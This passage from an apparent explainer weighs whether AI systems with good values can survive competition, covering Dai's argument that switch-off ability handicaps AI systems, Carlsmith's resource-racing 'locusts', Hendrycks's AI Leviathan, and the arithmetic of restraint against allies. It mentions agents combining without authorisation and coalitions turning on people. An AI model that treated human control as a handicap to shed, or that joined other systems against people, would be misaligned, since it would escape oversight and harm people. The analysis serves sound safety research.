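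Concern for the future can also be a handicap. A coalition that cares what its successors will want has to check each new system before relying on it. Suppose this coalition doubles in size every five weeks, while a rival that skips the checks doubles every four. If they start at the same size, the rival will be about six times as large after a year. But its unchecked systems might turn on one another, which could make the checking worth the slower growth.

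Some safety measures could also make it harder to find partners. Dai's example is a system that lets people switch it off or change it. If it merged with a system that nobody can switch off, the people who controlled the first system would gain power over the other's resources if the merged system had a switch, and lose control of their own system's resources if it didn't. Dai therefore thinks that keeping AI systems under human control may prevent them from merging and so make them less competitive.

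Carlsmith distinguishes these handicaps from races that make everyone worse off. If two countries build up their arsenals because each fears the other, both would benefit from agreeing to have fewer weapons, though they may find it hard to trust each other.

Two competing AI systems would have nothing to agree on if one of them wanted the race for its own sake. Carlsmith imagines AI systems he calls locusts, which value only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose that by burning up a whole galaxy, a system could reach the next one slightly sooner. A utilitarian system and one that wants to make paper clips would both rather use the galaxy for something else, so they could agree not to burn it. A locust has no other use for the galaxy, so it would gain nothing it values from agreeing to slow down.

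The locust is an extreme case, and Carlsmith admits that it is a bit of a cheat to pick a rival that values what others hope to prevent by agreement. Such a system may never exist, but he sees a gradual pressure in that direction, because a system that comes to value growth for its own sake will devote fewer resources to other things. How much locusts could take would also depend on whether defenders have the advantage. If whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it with few resources, slower coalitions would keep what they had already settled.

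Caring for people may also be only a small competitive disadvantage, because in a much richer world a coalition might be able to keep everyone in comfort with a tiny share of its resources. That disadvantage would matter less if something else rewarded good values.

### Customers and governments that choose

People who choose AI systems can favour those with good values, as breeders favour gentle dogs. Carlsmith distinguishes work from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children decide what the guard protects, even if they could not do the job themselves. Similarly, people could still decide what work is for even if AI systems became better than them at nearly all of it.

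People who prefer honest and kind AI systems would need to keep enough money to pay for them. Markets respond to what buyers want in proportion to what they can spend. If AI systems or a few rich people came to own most of the world's resources, markets would supply what those owners wanted, and everyone else's preference for honest and kind systems would have little effect.

Governments can also forbid practices that competition rewards, and they often tolerate the resulting disadvantage for decades. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. He thinks these countries could compete better if they relaxed the restrictions. If he is right, competition between countries must be fairly weak at present.

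Assadi doubts that competition will stay weak. Wealth per person cannot grow forever on fixed resources, and populations might then grow until most people had little to spare for anything but survival. He thinks any of three conditions could still stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements among many states, or an advantage for defenders so large that each state can ignore what its rivals do. If each condition independently has an even chance of appearing, the chance that none will appear is one in eight.

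### Coalitions that police violators

Hendrycks proposes that AI systems, with help from people, form a coalition against any system that tries to seize power. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a body to which people give up power in return for protection. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and takes whichever mates he wants. Human bullies have a harder time because weaker people have weapons and can band together against them, an arrangement the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. AI systems with different goals could join an AI Leviathan, since few of them would want another system to rule them.

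The coalition fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, and it can fail even if none is. Suppose the strongest system controls 40% of all resources. The others control 60% and can outmatch it if they all join, but if systems with a third of that 60% stay out of the fight, each side has 40%. Every member, as in any alliance, would prefer to leave the fighting to the others.

Hendrycks also warns that such a coalition could turn against people. The attack on Hugging Face described earlier shows that agents can already combine in ways nobody authorised. Hendrycks suggests making AI systems depend on people, as the algae inside a coral depend on it for shelter and give it most of the food they make. But he admits that evolution would work against this arrangement, because AI systems could be more efficient without people.

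A Leviathan protects its members from a tyrant, but it protects people only if they belong to it or if enough members care about them. Millidge therefore recommends giving good values to as many AI systems as possible. The systems need not agree on everything, as long as their values overlap enough to be decent for people. If somebody then released a system that wanted to turn the world into paper clips, the others would have good reason to unite against it.

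Punishment can hold almost any rule in place, so it could keep AI systems from harming people even if people had little power to protect themselves. Suppose most AI systems refused to trade with any system that harmed people, and with any system that ignored the boycott. Harming people would then be a bad policy even for a system that cared nothing about them. A boycott could equally enforce a rule against helping people, so it matters a great deal which rule most systems follow first.

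### An early lead

A coalition with good values could start with more resources than its rivals. If values made no difference to growth, a coalition that began with 90% of all resources should keep about 90%. If good values slowed its growth, a rival would still take time to catch up. For example, if the coalition grew by 9% a year and a rival with the other 10% of resources grew by 10% a year, the rival would need about 240 years to match it. If the rival grew by 12% a year, it would need only about 80.

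The coalition could use that time to establish rules that keep dangerous rivals from arising. Assadi argues that AI might help such rules last because AI systems do not die of old age and leave decisions to successors who disagree with them. They can also correct errors in their stored information, and people could reset them to an earlier version if their goals changed.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of this kind of control, at least over locusts, and he finds the prospect frightening. A coalition strong enough to stop dangerous rivals could also stop harmless ones, and it might not know which were which. It could become tyrannical or stop learning. An early lead would help a dictator with obedient AI systems as much as it would help a coalition that cared for people.

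### How many allies restraint must bring

A coalition with good values could also win if its restraint attracted enough allies to offset the cost. Suppose the coalition and a ruthless rival each have an income of 100 units a year. The coalition loses 20% of its income to restraint, such as checking its systems, compensating people it harms and forgoing the profits of fraud. That leaves it 80 units to compete with, against the rival's 100.

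Now suppose other groups trust the coalition because of its restraint, join it and follow the same rules. If these allies have an income of 25 units, the enlarged coalition has 125, spends 25 on restraint and has 100 left. This is the break-even point. In general, if restraint takes a share s of income and the allies' income is a times the coalition's own, the coalition comes out ahead when

(1 − s)(1 + a) > 1

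which means that a must be greater than s/(1 − s).

| Share of income spent on restraint | Allies' income needed to break even, as a share of the coalition's own |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 42.9% |
| 50% | 100% |

A coalition that spends a small share of its income on restraint needs few allies, but the number it needs rises faster than that share. The supply of allies also limits how much it can spend on restraint. If all the uncommitted groups together have an income of 20 units, the coalition cannot spend more than a sixth of its income on restraint without falling behind its rival. The rival may also gain allies by paying or threatening them. If this adds 10 units to the rival's income, a coalition that spends 20% on restraint needs allies with 37.5 units of income instead of 25.

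A rival that protects only potential allies is harder to beat than a ruthless one. Suppose the coalition spends 20% of its income on protecting others, with 12% going to groups that could become allies and 8% to people who have no power and no powerful friends. The selective rival spends only the 12%. If each starts with an income of 100 units and attracts allies with another 30, the coalition has 104 units left to compete with, which is enough to beat the ruthless rival but less than the selective rival's 114.4.

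To match the selective rival, the coalition needs allies with an income of 43 units. The extra 13 would have to come from groups that join because of how it treats the powerless, since the selective rival wins just as many allies through its restraint toward everyone else. Governments, churches and ordinary customers sometimes refuse to deal with companies that mistreat people who cannot fight back. They could make up the difference here in the same way, if they still controlled enough resources and could find out how each coalition treated the powerless.
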